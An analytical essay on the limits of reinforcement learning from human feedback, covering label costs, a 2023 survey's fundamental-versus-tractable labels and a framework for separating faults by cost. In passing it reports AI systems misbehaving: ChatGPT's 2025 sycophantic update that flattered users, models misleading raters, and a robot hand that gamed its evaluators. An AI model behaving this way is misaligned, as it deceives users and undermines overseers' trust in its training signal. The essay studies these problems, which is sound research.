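# Limits of training AI on human feedback: solvable in principle and solvable at acceptable cost

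## How training on human feedback works and where its costs arise

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the AI model then learns to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. Developers use RLHF for qualities that nobody can write down as a rule, such as tact or caution. It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) lists two others: instruction tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics.

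RLHF has many known faults, and some of them seem to come from limited spending. Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer medical questions and pays crowd workers, rather than doctors, to compare its answers. The workers like some answers that are wrong in ways a panel of doctors would catch, and the finished assistant keeps giving them. This may be a limit of RLHF itself or a result of how much the company chose to spend.

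Lay readers do miss such errors. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) used a language model to answer 150 questions that patients had posted to a telemedicine site. Four practising physicians judged whether each answer was accurate, choosing "yes", "maybe" or "no". Under a strict standard, in which three "maybe"s out of four were enough to fail an answer, 44% were of low accuracy. Lay participants, about a hundred in each experiment, then read a sample of these answers mixed with real doctors' replies. They rated the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors', and did no better than chance at telling whether a doctor or a machine had written a reply. The language model in that study is now old, so the 44% is no guide to current systems, but lay readers' ability to judge such answers has not improved comparably.

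A developer can also pay specialists. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 clinicians, who wrote ideal answers, rated responses or advised on how the model should treat users in distress. On a test of over 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, the share of responses that met OpenAI's guidelines rose from 27% to 92%. However, OpenAI scored the responses with its own automated test, and it changed the product around the model as well as the model's training. Clinicians' ratings showed a smaller gain, with 39% fewer undesired responses than from the older GPT-4o. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The spending therefore probably fixed much of the problem, but specialists disagree about what remains.

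### The three steps

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks RLHF into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the AI model against the reward model. The survey sorts the method's faults into "tractable" and "fundamental" ones.

Suppose a parent asks the medical assistant when to worry about a three-month-old's cough, and the assistant writes two answers. Answer A tells the parent to see a doctor if the baby feeds badly or struggles to breathe. Answer B is warmer and mostly says that coughs pass. A rater reads both and picks one, and that recorded choice is a label. The survey writes the label as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the person, x is the example (here the pair of answers), and ε is random noise, such as a lapse of attention.

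The company then fits the reward model to a large collection of such labels. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single number r, the reward. The standard link between these numbers and the raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry rule:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference in reward matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing. The rule gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers A if the two rewards are equal, 73% if A is one point ahead, and 95% if A is three points ahead. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising a loss for each label, −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer). If the reward model puts A one point ahead, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picked A and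 1.31 when the rater picked B. In the second case, training narrows the gap between the two rewards.

If 60 of every 100 raters pick the warm answer B, the best-fitting rewards put B ahead by log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41 points. The calculation doesn't allow for the possibility that the 60 are wrong, and a million more labels from similar raters would only make the 0.41 estimate more precise.

In the last step, the assistant answers many questions, the reward model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from changing too much. Raters don't have to read these answers, so a limited number of labels can train the assistant on far more questions than anyone rated. This is a large part of why RLHF is affordable. Mistakes that raters share also spread to those questions. The assistant that learned to prefer reassurance over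 warning signs when asked about coughs may well do the same for rashes and chest pain.

A similar problem arose in ChatGPT in April 2025, after an update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, and the model began to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, but some expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and withdrew it within days. The company already had the testers and overruled them, which shows that a developer can fail to use expert judgement for reasons other than its price.

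### What a label costs

The labour cost of feedback is a product of four numbers:

cost = comparisons × raters per comparison × time per label × wage

Multiplying the first two terms gives the number of labels, and the last two give the price of each. The result is a minimum cost because the formula leaves out recruiting and training raters, the vendor's margin, and computing.

*JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how to evaluate legal work, shows how much expert feedback can cost. Its 51 lawyers produced 1,530 pairwise preferences and 1,539 scores against marking schemes in about 242 hours, excluding a few records with implausibly long times. Each judgement took a little under five minutes on average. The study values the time at $48,500, or about $16 per judgement, with some of the lawyers at $125 an hour and others, from partner firms, at $1,000. At the higher rate, each judgement would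 cost nearly $80.

Elapsed time has to be counted separately because the hours worked do not determine it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on reward models, fewer than twenty annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over roughly nine months, spending at most five minutes on each comparison. At that pace, 100,000 labels take between 33 and 50 weeks. Specialists have less time to give. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), twenty clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing marking schemes for medical records, or about two hours a week each. A developer can finish sooner by hiring more people, but only up to a point. According to Lambert, buyers must book raters for mathematics or coding weeks ahead. A typical contract then delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early batches.

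All worked examples from here on use two prices. A crowd label costs $1.30, the estimate that *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) adopts for annotators' labour. An expert label costs $100, an illustrative figure. At these prices, 100,000 labels cost $130,000 from a crowd and $10 million from experts.

The crowd price is within the range of other estimates. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) calculated $0.67 from a commercial price list, and Lambert estimates that a human preference label in 2026 costs $1 or more, sometimes over $10.

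The expert price of $100 per comparison is harder to defend as typical. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI models, claims an average rate of $86 an hour according to Fortune (2026), and the clinical study above estimated $100 an hour for clinicians. At those rates $100 buys about an hour of work, and few comparisons take that long. The physicians of *ProMedical* (2026) needed about 30 minutes for each pair of medical answers, because they checked every answer against detailed criteria and a third physician settled disagreements. At $100 an hour, each label would cost $50. *ProMedical* in fact paid $4 per pair, or $8 an hour, and calls this competitive, though few physicians in rich countries would probably agree. The $100 figure therefore describes slow, careful work by well-paid people. If $20 is more realistic, the expert totals fall to a fifth, which is still about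 fifteen times the crowd's.

Lambert puts a smaller data contract at around $500,000. The crowd's $130,000 is well below that, and the experts' $10 million would pay for about twenty such contracts.

### Three ways the cost grows

Feedback costs more when the developer wants raters who are more expert or more careful, wants to cover more of the situations users bring, or has to wait longer to learn whether an answer was good.

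Better raters are paid more and spend longer on each label. A developer can also assign several raters to each comparison, but the effect depends on how accurate each rater is. If each rater picks the better of two answers 73% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three picks it 82% of the time, at three times the cost. If each picks the better answer only 40% of the time, as with the warm reply about the cough, the majority is right just 35% of the time, so the developer pays triple for a worse result. In that case, the developer has to change who does the rating or how they do it.

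Covering more situations requires more comparisons, and some of the situations that matter most are rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain around ten. Developers can instead select conversations that are likely to go wrong, as OpenAI did for its tests, but this works only for problems that someone has already thought to look for.

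Waiting to see how advice turns out adds little to wages but can take a lot of time. A rater can say within a minute which answer about a baby's cough reads better. Finding out whether the advice was good for the baby may take days, and for other kinds of advice it takes months. Until then, the developer must either delay the training run or rely on the rater's first impression.

The costs of expertise and coverage multiply. If 100,000 crowd labels cost $130,000, using experts instead raises the cost to $10 million. Asking three experts about each comparison then raises it to $30 million, and covering ten times as many situations raises it to $300 million. Expert labels for a narrow area cost far less. The psychiatrists and psychologists who checked OpenAI's mental-health work reviewed a little over 1,800 responses. OpenAI does not disclose what it paid them, but at $100 a response the reviews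 would have cost about $180,000, not much more than the 100,000 crowd labels. The medical company in the opening example could easily afford expert labels on that scale, but it might not be able to afford them for every question a patient could ask.

Developers and researchers have two main ideas for reducing these costs. The first, AI feedback, replaces human raters with an AI model that produces labels for less than a cent each, by Lambert's estimate. The second gives human raters AI assistants that help them find errors. This is one approach to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI models well with limited human time and attention.

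## How the 2023 survey separates fundamental from tractable limitations

Casper and colleagues call a limitation of RLHF fundamental when overcoming it "would require a method that is no longer a form of RLHF", and tractable when better methodology could deal with it within RLHF. Their survey labels ten problems fundamental and thirteen tractable, and its Appendix B gives a short reason for each label. Money is not part of either definition, but some of the reasons depend on it, and similar cost problems get different labels.

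The line between fundamental and tractable limitations depends heavily on what counts as RLHF. Casper and colleagues use the name only for methods that combine all three steps, which excludes training a language model directly on people's written comments, with no reward model. If the company with the medical assistant switched to that technique, it would no longer be doing RLHF, but it would still have to pay people who can tell good advice about a cough from bad advice. A fundamental limitation of RLHF can therefore be a limitation of its alternatives too. Casper and colleagues accept this in at least one case. They label as fundamental the problem that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, but in the appendix they call it "a broader limitation of AI alignment itself".

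The revised preprint also contains a confusing sentence about what the label "fundamental" implies. It says that better ways of doing RLHF can alleviate many fundamental problems, but that "they could be fully addressed with RLHF". The sentence appears twice and almost certainly lacks a "not". The next sentence advises developers to avoid these problems by not using RLHF, or to compensate for them with other safety measures, and the survey's closing discussion uses the phrase "cannot be fully solved by RLHF". In a September 2023 summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Casper likewise wrote that some problems "cannot fully be solved". When Casper and colleagues published the survey in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that December, they kept the revised preprint's abstract, which does not explain the two labels.

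With the "not" restored, a problem is fundamental if RLHF cannot solve it *fully*. A footnote applies a looser standard. It describes the distinction as soft and some cases as marginal, and gives the example of mistakes by careless raters, which count as tractable because they are "clearly addressable despite not being possible to eliminate entirely". Hardly any problem with human raters could be eliminated entirely, so the strict standard would make most problems with feedback fundamental, while the looser one would make many of them tractable.

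### Where price enters

One of the ten fundamental problems is the trade-off between the cost and the quality of feedback. Casper and colleagues call it fundamental because it is "unavoidable in practice", since diverse and high-quality examples require more effort (Appendix B). They give the example of long conversations, which take more work to judge. If a rater needs one minute for a short exchange and twenty for a long one, a developer can collect 60,000 judgements of short exchanges or 3,000 of long ones with 1,000 paid hours. If it buys only the short ones, the assistant will probably be worse in long conversations. Casper and colleagues add that limited budgets also push companies to cut corners, for example by taking free data from users, which may be biased or deliberately corrupted. OpenAI used free data of this kind in 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up clicks to ChatGPT's training.

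The survey gives the trade-off between rich and efficient feedback the same label for the same reason. A comparison is quick to make but records only which answer a rater prefers, not how strongly. In the survey's example, answers of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Answers of type B are worth 10, but raters notice this only 40% of the time and otherwise think them worthless. A then wins 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry rule puts A ahead by about 0.41 points. If the raters had given numbers instead, B would have averaged 4 and A only 1. But giving numbers takes more mental effort than comparing, and raters often calibrate them badly. More money pays for the extra effort, but it may do less to improve calibration, partly because people don't know how to put a number on an answer.

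The survey classifies the difficulty and expense of evaluating reward models as tractable. Developers usually have no true reward to compare the reward model with, so they train an AI model against it and examine the result, which is expensive and noisy. Appendix B classifies the problem as tractable because developers can address it "by performing thorough and expensive evaluations".

These two lines of reasoning are hard to reconcile. If thorough, expensive evaluation solves one problem, then thorough, expensive data collection should solve much of the other. And if finite budgets make the trade-off between cost and quality unavoidable in practice, they also limit how thoroughly a developer can test.

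The wording of the problems may explain the different labels. A trade-off exists at every finite budget. In the example above, a developer with 10,000 hours instead of 1,000 still gives up twenty short judgements for every long one, but can now collect 30,000 long judgements, which may well be enough. So we can infer little from an inescapable trade-off about whether the feedback will be good enough at a price the developer can pay. A problem described as "difficult and expensive", by comparison, already sounds like one that money can fix.

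Evaluation could also be treated more leniently because a test needs only a sample, although the survey does not include this argument. To estimate a failure rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, a developer needs expert judgements on about 1,800 randomly chosen responses, or $180,000 at $100 each. That number stays the same however many questions users ask. Training data has no such stopping point, because it has to teach the model what to do with questions that nobody rated. I find this argument only partly convincing as a defence of the label, since the same sample would probably contain no example of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses.

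The survey's main text gives another reason to doubt that evaluation is hard only because it is expensive. Developers both train and test a reward model on human approval, so the same errors tend to appear in both. If crowd workers preferred the warm but unhelpful reply about the baby's cough, similar workers would probably pass an assistant that gives it. Doctors might not, so the money has to go to evaluators who are less likely to share the original workers' errors.

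The table lists ten of the 23 problems, with shortened reasons from Appendix B. Its last column is an interpretation, because the survey does not sort its reasons into those about solvability in principle and those about acceptable cost.

| Problem | Survey's label | Reason in Appendix B | Price or possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters make careless mistakes | Tractable, marginal | Better working conditions and quality checks help, though people will always make some mistakes | Mostly price |
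| Raters cannot judge difficult tasks well | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited, and models may exceed it | Possibility |
| Models can mislead raters | Fundamental | Nobody can fully overcome human fallibility, especially when training exploits it | Possibility |
| Cost trades off against quality | Fundamental | Good and varied examples take more effort | Price |
| Rich feedback trades off against efficient feedback | Fundamental | Richer annotations take more effort | Price |
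| One reward function cannot represent a diverse society | Fundamental | This limits AI alignment in general | Possibility |
| Reward models generalise badly | Fundamental, marginal | Better sampling helps, but a finite sample is never perfect | Both |
| Optimisation exploits errors in the reward model | Fundamental | This can always happen if the reward model is imperfect | Possibility |
| Evaluating reward models is difficult and expensive | Tractable | Thorough and expensive evaluations address it | Price |
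| Attackers can exploit the trained model | Tractable, marginal | Guaranteed robustness has proved out of reach, but robust training helps | Possibility, for a complete fix |

A problem can be labeled tractable even if a fix would be expensive or does not yet exist. Reinforcement learning is unstable and hard to reproduce, but the appendix classifies this problem as tractable because "advancements in RL methodology" can address it. The remedy given for biases that a model picks up from internet text is "improved base models". Both labels depend on a forecast about research that more or better raters would do little to advance.

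### The marginal cases

Casper and colleagues describe five of the 23 problems as marginal. They class two of these as tractable: careless mistakes and adversarial exploits (inputs crafted to make the model misbehave). They class the other three as fundamental: reward models that generalise badly, AI models that fail in use even though every reward in training was correct, and the difficulty of capturing one person's values in a reward function. The appendix describes most of these problems in nearly the same way, as ones that developers can reduce but not eliminate.

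The 2023 survey classifies careless rater mistakes as tractable and badly generalising reward models as fundamental, although both problems can be reduced and neither can be eliminated. According to the survey, people will never fully overcome careless mistakes, but better working conditions and quality assurance can address them. Some remedies look straightforward. For instance, companies often pay raters per example, which rewards haste, and they could pay by the hour instead. The survey also says that better sampling "can and should" address poor generalisation in reward models, but that no finite sample perfectly represents an unlimited range of situations.

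One text of the survey's preprint, apparently the earlier of two, labels bad generalisation by reward models as tractable. The revised text keeps the heading but changes the label to fundamental, which suggests uncertainty about the classification. Either label fits the facts in the appendix, depending on how much remaining error the reader is willing to accept.

The finite-sample argument in the appendix is limited because it doesn't address how large the error is or how fast it falls as the sample grows. A poll of 1,000 voters doesn't represent an electorate perfectly either, but it is still useful. The main text makes a stronger argument, citing work by Skalse and colleagues, that many different reward functions can fit the same feedback even with infinite training data. Some of that ambiguity is harmless, since only differences in reward matter. But other reward functions may agree on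 everything raters saw and disagree about a new kind of question. More labels of the old kind can't settle which of them is right, though labels on the new kind could, if the developer knew to ask for them.

The entry on adversarial exploits is odder. The appendix labels the problem tractable because robust training can address it, but also says that certified robustness, a mathematical guarantee that no attack of a given type will succeed, "has empirically been intractable". The main text cites attacks that beat even "superhuman" systems, so the remaining risk may be large. The tractable label is hard to reconcile with the treatment of raters who can be misled, which the survey calls a fundamental problem because human fallibility "cannot fully be overcome".

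There may be good reason to worry more about misled raters than about careless ones. A tired rater's slips are partly random, and averaging over several raters removes some of them. But training that rewards an AI model for approval favours answers that raters wrongly approve of, and the model goes on to exploit the errors that remain after each round of corrections. More spending might then only move the problem elsewhere. Careless mistakes can also be shared, though. Casper and colleagues point out that raters who must pick text satisfying certain constraints may all come to prefer evasive answers. Still, I think whether training selects for an error is a better test of whether it is fundamental than whether anyone can remove it completely.

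### From "cannot evaluate" to "not feasible in practice"

The entry on difficult tasks has the most ambitious heading in the part of the survey about raters: "Humans cannot evaluate performance on difficult tasks well." The survey argues that people can give poor feedback when an output is hard to judge, even with perfect information and extended time, and that this will be especially true of models that surpass human ability. It cites a study of model-written summaries in which raters with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors.

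The survey then says that raters might in principle have all the information they need if they put in extensive research and effort, but that "this may not be feasible in practice". This limitation is about cost, since a developer who paid for that work could get a correct judgement. The passage ends with tasks on which *non-expert* people struggle to grade answers, where a developer could hire experts and see how far that helps. Within one paragraph, the word "humans" covers three groups: everyone, raters on a realistic schedule, and people without training in the subject.

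Part of the survey's case for a fundamental limitation is that raters may have what they need in principle but cannot feasibly use it. A very similar situation appears under partial observability, where raters don't see everything that matters. In one experiment, people judged a robotic hand from flat images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of towards the object, because the two looked alike. The survey calls this problem tractable, since developers can show raters more. But it adds that limits on time, attention or care can amount to partial observability even when a rater has full information. A lawyer with ten minutes for a 200-page contract would fit that description, and would also be a rater who has the necessary information but cannot feasibly use it.

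Appendix B replaces the practical argument with the claim that human cognitive capacity is limited and that people "cannot be expected to properly evaluate" superhuman models on complex tasks. This is a coherent reason for calling the problem fundamental, and it does not depend on cost, but it covers fewer cases than the main text does. When a crowd worker misses an error in a medical answer that most doctors would catch, the failure reflects the worker and the budget more than the limits of human intelligence.

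### An earlier argument from cost

The idea that RLHF might become too expensive is older than the survey. Early in 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie collected about twenty objections to the method in *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about AI risk and rationality. His ninth objection is that RLHF needs a great deal of human feedback and that models still fail afterwards. By his own rough estimate, the dataset used to align ChatGPT cost about $1 million.

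Segerie argued that one million dollars had not been enough to stop ordinary failures, and that stopping them completely might take much more. He expected the cost to rise as systems improved, because judging more advanced systems may require more complex data, and he thought it might become prohibitive. He also thought there might be too few qualified annotators. A richer developer can hire experts who charge a lot, but if a task is beyond nearly everyone, a higher wage doesn't produce more people who can do it.

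Segerie wrote in the same post that the cost was "not currently a significant problem", because $1 million was little money for OpenAI. In a footnote he added that he would pay far more for an aligned AI and that the sum should be treated as a lower bound. He also thought that feedback from AI models might remove the need for human labels.

At the prices used in the worked examples, $1 million buys about 770,000 crowd labels or 10,000 expert ones. Broad coverage by panels of experts would cost $300 million, or 300 times as much. The estimate is therefore a better guide to what a developer had perhaps spent by early 2023 than to what careful feedback would cost. Segerie's reasoning is sounder than his number. He asks whether a particular company can afford the feedback, and his answer could change as the cost or the company grows.

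Segerie's list also separates cost from rater error, which the survey sometimes treats as one problem. His tenth objection, directly after the one about cost, is that human raters make systematic errors, and he adds that this remains true of people who earn a reasonable $50 an hour. He is therefore claiming that better pay does not fix the problem.

Segerie's post had some influence on the survey, which he co-authored. In a reply under *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, the July 2023 forum post announcing the survey, a co-author wrote that they had paid particular attention to his list when designing the paper. Within a few months, the cost of feedback went from an objection that Segerie considered minor for OpenAI to a limitation labelled "fundamental". The two judgements are compatible, since a trade-off can be permanent and still cost little, though a reader who sees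 only the label is unlikely to realise this.

### Advice for practice, and how later work uses it

The best defence of the survey is its practical purpose. Casper and colleagues explain that RLHF is both a technique for studying alignment and a way of aligning deployed systems, and that they focus on the latter. Developers of such systems have finite budgets, so it makes little difference to them that unlimited spending would solve a problem. The survey's advice for problems it labels fundamental, to avoid them or compensate for them with other safety measures, is sensible for a company that cannot afford the full solution. Casper and colleagues also state the qualification in the appendix, where they describe both trade-offs as unavoidable *in practice*.

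This defence justifies a warning about cost, but it does less to justify the criterion that a fundamental limitation requires a method other than RLHF. Most of the alternatives also need data, and good data takes effort whatever the method. The survey notes that demonstrations, in which people show a model what to do instead of rating its attempts, are often harder to gather than ratings. The defence also doesn't explain why expensive evaluation is tractable, since the company's budget is just as limited for testing a model as for training one. A practical guide could have handled both problems by saying roughly what an adequate solution costs and what to do if that is too expensive.

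Researchers who cite the survey can also easily drop the words "in practice". *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should govern groups of AI agents with rules and sanctions while the agents are running, instead of relying on training alone. It credits the survey with separating "tractable engineering challenges from fundamental theoretical limitations" and says that the latter "cannot be resolved through better implementation". "Theoretical" is the paper's own word, and it does not fit a trade-off that exists because long conversations take time to read. On this reading, no improvement in implementing RLHF could resolve any of the ten fundamental problems. The survey is less absolute. It says that better methods can alleviate many of these problems and that more high-quality data "can help with many challenges".

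The limitations that Pierucci and colleagues go on to discuss are mostly not about cost. They argue that if a model can win approval by deceiving its raters, the ratings alone cannot show whether it is doing so. They also argue that no single reward function can satisfy groups whose preferences truly conflict. Hiring more raters of the same kind would solve neither problem. Their third example, the difficulty of representing one person's values, supports their case less well. Casper and colleagues call that problem marginal and say that better modelling can reduce it but not remove it.

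Pierucci and colleagues also extend the survey's limitations to every method based on preferences, including Constitutional AI. In this technique, developed by the AI company Anthropic, an AI model judges answers for harm by a set of written principles. The extension is plausible for deception, because a model can learn to game an AI judge as well as a human one. It is less plausible for the cost trade-offs, because an AI judge can read a long conversation for a small fraction of what a person charges. A developer who switches to AI judges may therefore no longer have to choose between long conversations and short ones, provided the AI's judgements are good enough to use.

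## Cheap to fix, costly to fix, and not fixable at any price

Whether money can remove a fault depends on how much of it the developer will tolerate. A company might accept a medical assistant that gives bad advice in 3% of conversations, or it might insist on 0.1%. Write ε for this tolerance, and C(ε) for the least the company must spend, within a given method, to bring the fault down to ε. If no finite sum is enough, C(ε) is infinite. Write B for the acceptable cost, which depends on who pays and on what the fault does to users. Every fault then falls into one of three classes:

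- **Cheap to fix:** C(ε) ≤ B.
- **Cost-bound:** B < C(ε) < ∞. A fix exists but costs more than the acceptable amount.
- **Not fixable on any budget:** C(ε) = ∞.

The examples below give C(ε) in dollars, but it also includes experts' hours and months of waiting. A fix that costs $50,000 and takes three years is cost-bound for a company that has to release its product this year. C(ε) is the least cost of a fix, so a company that spends $5 million badly has not shown that the fault costs that much to fix.

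### One fault in all three classes

Suppose the company trains its assistant on crowd labels at $1.30 each, and the share of bad answers has two parts. One part shrinks as the company buys more labels and equals 1,000/n after n labels. The other stays at 2%, because on those questions most of the crowd prefers the wrong answer:

share of bad answers = 2% + 1,000/n

With 100,000 labels, which cost $130,000, 3% of the answers are bad. Reducing that to 2.1% takes a million labels and $1.3 million, and reducing it to 2.01% takes ten million labels and $13 million. No number of crowd labels would reduce it to 2%.

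Now suppose that experts cost $100 a label and share a mistake on only 0.2% of questions, and that the rest of the error shrinks as before. The table shows the cost of meeting each error tolerance.

| Tolerance | Cost with crowd labels | Cost with expert labels | Class if $1 million is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $130,000 | About $3.6 million | Cheap to fix |
| 1% | No sum is enough | $12.5 million | Cost-bound |
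| 0.1% | No sum is enough | No sum is enough | Not fixable on any budget |

These numbers are invented, and real error rates don't fall so neatly. A company that could tell which questions the crowd gets wrong could also send only those to experts, and so reach 1% for less than $12.5 million.

At a tolerance of zero, almost every fault becomes unfixable at any price. Even if the crowd shared no mistakes, 1,000/n would never reach zero. The argument by Casper and colleagues that no finite sample is perfect applies only to ε = 0, so a 1% error could still be cheap to reach. Anyone classifying a fault should therefore set the tolerance first. Otherwise, a critic of RLHF who chooses zero and a developer who chooses 5% can put the same fault in different classes even though they agree on all the facts.

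### What an unlimited budget buys

The unlimited-budget test asks whether a limitation would remain if raters, expertise, coverage and time were free. Its answer depends on what exactly the money buys. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues give a fuller formula for a label, which helps to list the options:

y = f(v(π, x), H, c)

Here π is the AI model in training, x is the example, and v determines what the rater sees of them. H is the rater and c is the context, which can include how rushed the rater is. If a company buys more labels of the same kind, it gets more values of y, but v, H and c don't change. Hiring better raters changes H, and giving them more time changes c. Better tools change v, for instance by showing the rater what happens when code runs.

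One of these resources can easily fix a fault that another cannot fix at all. In the case of the robotic hand that learned to hover between the viewer and the object, a million more raters looking at the same flat image would not have seen how far away the hand was, but a second camera would probably have solved the problem cheaply. Unlimited time was not enough for the raters who missed errors in model-written summaries, though more expertise or better tools might have been.

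The test also has to specify how good the raters can be. If it allows raters wiser than anyone alive, a developer can imagine one who knows everything, and almost every problem with human judgement disappears. The test would then no longer separate the second class from the third. A more useful test assumes that the budget can hire the best people alive, whose time is still limited. If only thirty people in the world can judge a certain kind of proof, a larger budget raises their fees but doesn't give them more time.

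Tools raise a similar problem, since a developer with unlimited money could pay researchers to invent new ones. *Feasibility Four Ways* (Hamlin, 2017), a paper in political philosophy, separates what the laws of nature allow from what people can do with the knowledge they have. Space flight was always possible in the first sense but became possible in the second only in the twentieth century. If the unlimited-budget test counts every tool anyone might ever invent, nobody can know the result. It is better to count only tools that exist or that people already know how to build, and to accept that a fault may leave the third class when someone invents a new tool.

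### Three questions behind the word "fundamental"

The survey calls a problem "fundamental" if RLHF cannot solve it, but readers can easily take the word to mean that no fix exists, that no fix exists within RLHF, or that no one can afford the fix. To keep these meanings separate, let C_RLHF(ε) be the least cost within RLHF and C_any(ε) the least cost by any method. C_any is never larger than C_RLHF, because "any method" includes RLHF.

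Fixing a problem within RLHF can cost far more than fixing it another way. Suppose a company wants its assistant to calculate drug doses from a patient's weight. Under RLHF, the reward model can only estimate whether a new calculation is right, so the assistant may learn to give wrong doses that the reward model scores highly. More labels make these errors rarer but may never eliminate them. Alternatively, a programmer can write a short program that computes the correct dose and rewards the assistant only when its answer matches. This method uses neither raters nor a reward model, so it is no longer RLHF.

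At a very strict tolerance, this fault is therefore fundamental to RLHF, yet fixing it would take a programmer perhaps a few days. The survey would be correct to call it fundamental, but that wouldn't make it insoluble or expensive to fix. The fix is possible because the correct dose follows from a formula that a program can compute, whereas no program of that kind can tell whether a reply to a worried parent is tactful.

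Other fixes stay entirely within RLHF but cost more than most companies could pay. Broad coverage by panels of three experts, for example, would cost $300 million. Casper and colleagues also accept that leaving RLHF would not be enough to fix some faults, such as the difficulty of representing a diverse society.

### Four test cases

**A careless label** occurs when a rater who knows that answer A is better clicks on B by mistake. Suppose each rater independently slips 10% of the time. A majority of five raters is then wrong in about 0.9% of comparisons, and a majority of nine in about 0.09%. At crowd prices, five raters cost $6.50 per comparison and nine cost $11.70, compared with $1.30 for one. Adding raters never brings the error to zero, but it can bring the error down to any level above zero at a finite and usually low price.

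Raters may not judge independently, however. Casper and colleagues note that raters increasingly pass their work to chatbots. If five raters paste the question into the same chatbot, the company pays for five labels but gets roughly one opinion. It then needs to supervise its raters better, because hiring more won't help.

Suppose an assistant writes working code that checks passwords one character at a time and stops at the first wrong character. An attacker who measures the response time can work out the password piece by piece. The survey cites a study by Perry and colleagues (2022) in which people missed security flaws that an AI coding assistant had introduced. If one programmer in twenty notices the flaw, a majority vote will almost always approve the code, however many programmers take part. Labels from specialists can fix this fault, but more labels from ordinary programmers can't.

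The cost of fixing this bug depends on how much code the specialists have to read. Reviewing 100,000 samples at $100 each costs $10 million. If only 2% of the samples deal with passwords or other sensitive matters, and the company can identify them, reviewing those costs $200,000. If the acceptable cost is $1 million, the bug is cost-bound when specialists have to review every sample, but cheap to fix when they only have to review the sensitive ones.

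**Disagreement about values.** When a terminally ill patient asks an AI assistant about assisted dying, some raters think it should explain the options and others think it should decline. Casper and colleagues cite three studies in which raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness, which money can reduce, but the rest may remain however long people think about the question.

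The cost depends on what counts as an error. If the aim is to find out which answer most people prefer, and 60% prefer an explanation, a poll of 101 raters identifies the majority about 98% of the time and costs $131. If the aim is to give every user an answer they accept, and the assistant has to treat everyone alike, at least 40% of users will be dissatisfied on any budget. A company could give different users different answers, but it would have to know who wants what, and more labels may not reveal that. The survey cites a proof by Zhao and colleagues (2016) that comparisons without further context cannot identify a mixture of reward functions. A 60–40 split might come from two groups with firm views, or from many people who are each undecided. Recording which rater gave which label would cost very little and could help to separate these possibilities, but it would not help if the company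 has to settle the question the same way for everybody.

**No living person can judge the output.** Suppose an AI model designs a treatment whose effects no doctor can predict from the design, however long they study it. Raters can still pick the design they prefer, but their choice reflects how convincing the description is, so the model would learn from more labels to write more convincing descriptions. As long as raters must judge from the design alone, C(ε) is infinite for any tolerance stricter than what guessing would achieve.

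However, a clinical trial might show whether the treatment works. The raters could then judge the results even though they could not judge the design, so the fault could be fixed with enough money and time. An output belongs in the third class only if no expert, tool or later result reveals its quality. That condition is stricter than being too difficult for people to evaluate on sight, so clear examples are hard to find.

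### Computable and feasibly computable

Computer scientists have long distinguished problems that a machine can solve from problems that it can solve in a reasonable time. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, explains that the founders of the field asked in the 1930s what a machine could compute at all. Once computers became common, researchers found that almost every problem they cared about was computable, so it became more useful to ask which problems a computer could solve efficiently.

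One of Aaronson's examples comes from a 1956 letter in which the logician Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can always settle this in a finite time by trying all 2^n strings of n bits and checking each one. But if n is 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before the computer finishes.

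In 1965, Alan Cobham proposed a set of axioms for the functions that a computer can feasibly compute. Addition and multiplication are feasible, for instance, and so is any calculation that feeds the result of one feasible calculation into another. Exponentiation is not, because writing down the result may take exponentially many digits. Although the axioms don't refer to machines or time limits, the functions they define are exactly those that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n².

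RLHF also relies on answers being easier to check than to find, an asymmetry that complexity theorists study. A Sudoku solution, for example, is easy to check but may be very hard to find. Developers likewise count on raters to recognise a good answer more easily than they could write one. With the treatment that no doctor can assess, checking is as hopeless as finding.

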